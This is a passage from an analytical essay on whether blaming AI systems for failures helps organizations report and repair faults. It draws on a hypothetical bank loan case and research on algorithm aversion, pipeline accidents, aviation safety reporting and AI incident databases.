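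These experiments show that people sometimes learn little from failure, but they don't show that blaming a machine is the reason. A better test would record what people blamed and whether they were right to. Springer Nature Communities' *When success doesn't stick* describes a study in which a cartoon robot sometimes altered the feedback participants received, and participants had to decide each time whether it had. The researchers knew the answer, so they could tell when blaming the robot was justified. The same method could be used to test whether people who wrongly blame the robot improve more slowly.

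Even if blaming the software slows an officer's learning, it could speed up the software's repair. An officer who says "the software got it wrong" may report the fault, even if she changes nothing about her own work. One who says "I should have opened the payslips" may open them next time but never mention the software to anyone. The bank needs officers both to check more carefully and to report faults. Critics of scapegoating worry that people will blame AI for human failures, but the low-vision users made the opposite mistake and took the AI's failures for their own.

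Blaming the software might also make a failure easier to talk about. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2020) found that people share too little of what they learn from failures. A loan officer may be embarrassed to tell her colleagues that she wrongly refused someone a loan, but less embarrassed to warn them that the software misreads certain payslips. She would plausibly share more in the second case, but the study did not test this with AI.

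### What organizations pay attention to

Companies can investigate only so many things at once, so the cause they settle on for one failure may determine which later failures they prevent. In *Driven to Distraction*, Park, Lehman and Ramanujam (2023) studied accidents that American natural gas pipeline operators reported to their regulator between 2002 and 2012. After accidents caused by human error, operators had fewer failures from human error but more from other causes. The researchers argue that human error attracts so much attention that companies neglect their other risks. Their analysis of the text of accident reports, their simulations and a supplementary study all supported this explanation.

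This is a reason to think that blaming the AI could sometimes help. If the bank blames the officer for the wrongful refusal, it may retrain its officers, write a new rule about payslips and discipline someone. Its officers may then make fewer careless mistakes while the software keeps misreading incomes. If the bank blames the software, it is more likely to ask the developer what went wrong.

But the same study found that companies learned less from failures they had not attributed to human error. Those failures attracted less attention, so a bank that records the refusal as a "software fault" might forget about it. The study therefore suggests that blaming a person draws attention away from equipment, but it doesn't show that blaming equipment draws attention to it. People might pay more attention to an AI failure than to a corroded pipe because they are more likely to get angry with an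 AI, but this is a guess.

The pipeline accidents also had different causes, and the researchers did not vary whom a company blamed for the same accident. A company that has an accident through human error may have different problems from one that has a leak. To isolate the effect of blame, researchers would need to compare companies that had similar accidents but attributed them to different causes.

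Companies often have some choice about whether to blame the AI or the person using it. Killoran and Park mention two outages in Amazon's cloud computing business that a report attributed to an AI coding agent. Amazon attributed both to user error. Both explanations can be true when a person misuses an AI that is easy to misuse, but they suggest different repairs.

Other research suggests that blaming any single party may be a mistake. Zillman (2015) reports on an *Academy of Management Journal* study that found organizations deal less adequately with problems they can attribute to one person than with problems that have wider causes. When failures are concentrated in this way, people attribute responsibility narrowly, "whether accurate or not", investigate less thoroughly and make fewer of the systemwide changes they need. Blaming a piece of software can be just as narrow. A bank that replaces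 the software may never ask why it gave officers so many files that they stopped opening payslips, and the same tired officers will be checking the new software's work.

Narrow blame has some advantages, though. *Praise-Many, Blame-Fewer* used computer simulations of groups to compare ways of assigning credit and fault, and found that groups often did best by praising many members after a success and blaming few after a failure. The results depended on whether blamed members were motivated to improve. An officer or a developer may be motivated to improve, but the software isn't, so blaming it can help only by motivating someone else, such as a developer who would have to pay for the harm.

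How the bank describes the failure may matter as well. *Firms learn more from 'knowledge-gap' failures than mere 'slip-ups,' says study* (Ciciora, 2024) reports that University of Illinois researchers divided recalls into those caused mostly by slip-ups in a process and those caused mostly by gaps in design knowledge. Firms learned more after the design failures, and how much they learned also depended on their capacity for innovation. The wrongful refusal involves both kinds of failure, because the officer skipped a step and the software's engineers had not prepared it for that payslip format. If the bank records only the skipped step, it may miss the part of the failure it could learn more from. But the firms in this study may have learned more from design failures because there was more to discover, rather than because of how they described them.

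### Reporting without punishment

Much of aviation's information about near misses comes from the people involved. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets American pilots, air traffic controllers and others report safety problems confidentially. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The aviation regulator generally does not penalize a pilot for an unintentional violation if she reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

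The case for such systems is that people hide errors if they expect to suffer for revealing them. A speaker on the podcast Freakonomics argues that fear of litigation keeps hospitals silent about their mistakes. Amy Edmondson, a psychologist at Harvard Business School, shares this worry and cites a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center who gave a patient the wrong drug. The patient died, and a jury later convicted the nurse. Edmondson accepts that the nurse made an error, but says the hospital also labelled and stored drugs badly, for example by arranging them alphabetically. If other nurses respond to the conviction by keeping quiet about near misses, hospitals will find it harder to discover such problems before somebody dies. This is an expert's opinion about one case and doesn't measure how many reports the conviction prevented.

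A bank that blames its software might get some of the same benefit by accident. An officer who expects the software to be blamed has less to fear from reporting its mistakes. This would work against the suspected tendency of supervisors who expect less blame to correct and report fewer errors.

But a pilot has to file a report to be protected, while an officer whose manager always blames the software gets the same protection if she says nothing. She has less to fear from reporting, but no more to gain. Reporting also takes time, and it may reveal that she accepted the refusal without opening the file. A bank that wants reports would do better to promise not to discipline officers for honest mistakes they report promptly, while still expecting them to explain mistakes they conceal.

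The bank could make such a promise without blaming the software, leaving the cause open until somebody had investigated. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* similarly urges leaders to build shared accounts of what happened with an AI instead of assigning blame. The argument seems sensible, but advice to managers is not evidence that AI systems improve faster when managers follow it.

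If the bank did introduce protected reporting, it would probably receive more error reports, and an executive might conclude that the software had got worse. Edmondson met this problem in her research on hospital teams in the 1990s. The better-run teams seemed to make more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. To find out whether errors had actually increased, the bank would need another measure, such as rechecking a random sample of files.

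### Checking more or using it less

The opposite prediction says that people who blame an AI watch it more closely. But someone who has seen an AI fail might just use it less. The bank could easily confuse the two, since officers override more recommendations in both cases. Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations, of which 95 are right, and that an officer who rejects one makes the opposite decision. These invented figures show three ways she might behave after a scandal:

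| The officer's behaviour | Right recommendations rejected | Wrong recommendations rejected | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on unchanged | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Checks more carefully | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Distrusts everything | 30 | 2 | 33 |

The distrustful officer overrides the software 32 times and the careful one five times. A bank that counted overrides would think the distrustful officer was the better supervisor, although she makes far more wrong decisions than an officer who never checks anything.

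The best-known experiments on this subject found that people use an algorithm less after seeing it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on forecasts, such as predictions of how well business students would perform. Some participants first saw how accurate a statistical model's forecasts were. These participants were less likely to bet on the model than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it do better than a human. People lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human who made the same mistake.

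These participants had to choose between the model and a human, and they had no supporting documents, such as payslips, to check. They could respond to the model's mistakes only by abandoning it. In later experiments, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. An officer who can correct the software may therefore be less inclined to give up on it, though her corrections won't necessarily be good.

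Dietvorst's experiments are more than a decade old. People don't always stop using an AI after it errs. Most of the physicians who classified heart sounds with a failing AI did not conclude that it was malfunctioning, so they had no reason to abandon it or ask anyone to repair it.

Mistakes by generative AI may be especially hard to learn from. A formula that misreads one kind of payslip will misread the next one in the same way, so an officer who knows about the fault knows which files to check. A chatbot may invent a fact in one answer and get a similar question right a minute later, so its user learns that it makes mistakes but not which answers to doubt. She might check everything for a while, then stop when most of it turns out to be right.

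These experiments show that errors can reduce trust. But Dietvorst's group measured confidence, not blame, so the experiments don't show that blaming an AI makes people better at catching its next mistake.

### Who hears the complaint

Even well-founded blame leads to a repair only if it reaches someone who can change the system. The man who lost his house will probably complain to the bank. If the bank bought its software from a developer, the officer who reads his complaint cannot repair the software herself. She has to tell her manager, who has to tell the developer, whose staff have to find an engineer. Any of these people may fail to pass the complaint on.

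Many people who could complain never do. The lawsuit that Killoran and Park discuss alleges that the American insurer UnitedHealth used an AI system called nH Predict to deny care that physicians had approved. The patients' families say the company knew the system had a 90% error rate but counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the system only guided human reviewers, who made all the decisions.

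The 90% figure is reportedly the share of appealed denials that were overturned. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the system may have been wrong less often in the denials that weren't appealed. Appeals can show that a system makes mistakes without giving a reliable estimate of how many.

A fault can also stay hidden for a long time if few people appeal. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 100 people, and each has a 1% chance of complaining. If they act independently, the chance that nobody complains is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Greater anger at AI might lead more people to complain, which is probably the simplest way blaming an AI could help to repair it. But applicants have no reason to blame an AI if they don't know it was involved, and they can't say what it got wrong if they don't know what income the software recorded.

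Public databases are another way for reports of failures to reach developers. The AI Incident Database, inspired by aviation safety databases, collects AI failures from the news and other media. *From Incidents to Insights* analyses 962 of its incidents and acknowledges that the database has fallen short of its original purpose. Media reports are a poor source of information about implementation failures. A newspaper might report that a bank's AI refused a qualified man, but its reporter is unlikely to know that the software counts only the first of two payments on a fortnightly payslip. Journalists also tend to hear about dramatic failures, whereas pilots can report near misses that no newspaper would print.

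*From Incidents to Insights* proposes using the database to study how developers, the companies that deploy AI, victims and lawmakers respond to one another after a failure. This could help researchers find out who accepts responsibility and who avoids it, but it would be less useful to an engineer trying to reproduce a fault.

The bank could also send the developer a record of every recommendation that its officers overrule, which wouldn't depend on anyone complaining or blaming the software. But if an officer approves an applicant whom the software recommended refusing, the record doesn't show why. She might have found the right income, known the applicant or pressed the wrong button. An opinion article on AIhub argues that when workers flag an AI's errors, companies treat their assessments as training signals instead of professional judgments, and that these workers lack the authority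 to fix the failures they keep correcting. If that is common, asking an officer for a one-sentence explanation and letting her speak to the engineers might achieve more than collecting more overrides.

Blame could create pressure to repair a system but contribute very little to the diagnosis, because engineers need a specific report. "Your software ruined my life" may persuade an executive to act, but it doesn't help an engineer find the fault. "It recorded £1,450 from a payslip that shows £2,900" does, especially with the payslip attached.

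### The missing link

None of these studies tracks whether an AI improves after people blame it for a failure. The surgery study infers blame from performance, the pipeline study compares causes of accidents, and Dietvorst's experiments end with people choosing a forecast. Killoran and Park describe how blame might lead to repairs but do not measure any. The studies also do not test the last step in the suspected chain, that systems improve more slowly when their supervisors report less.

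Comparing AI systems that attract a lot of blame with those that attract little would not show whether blame helps or hinders repair. Serious faults probably provoke more blame and get repaired sooner, so blame could appear to speed up repairs even if it had no effect. Companies may also quietly repair a fault before many people hear of it. Such faults would be repaired quickly with little blame, which would make blame look useless or harmful.

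A fairer test could use several banks that run the same software. Researchers would randomly assign the banks' officers one of three forms for reporting errors. The first might begin by asking what the software did wrong, the second by asking what the officer could have done differently, and the third by asking only what happened. Within each group, the researchers could protect half the officers from discipline for mistakes they reported. The researchers would then count the reports detailed enough for an engineer to reproduce the fault.

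Measuring repairs would be harder, because a developer who fixed the software for one bank would normally fix it for all of them. The researchers could instead follow each fault separately, recording which form first alerted the developer to it, how long the repair took and whether the error came back. They would also need to plant some known faults in a test version of the software, because otherwise they would not learn about the faults that nobody reported.
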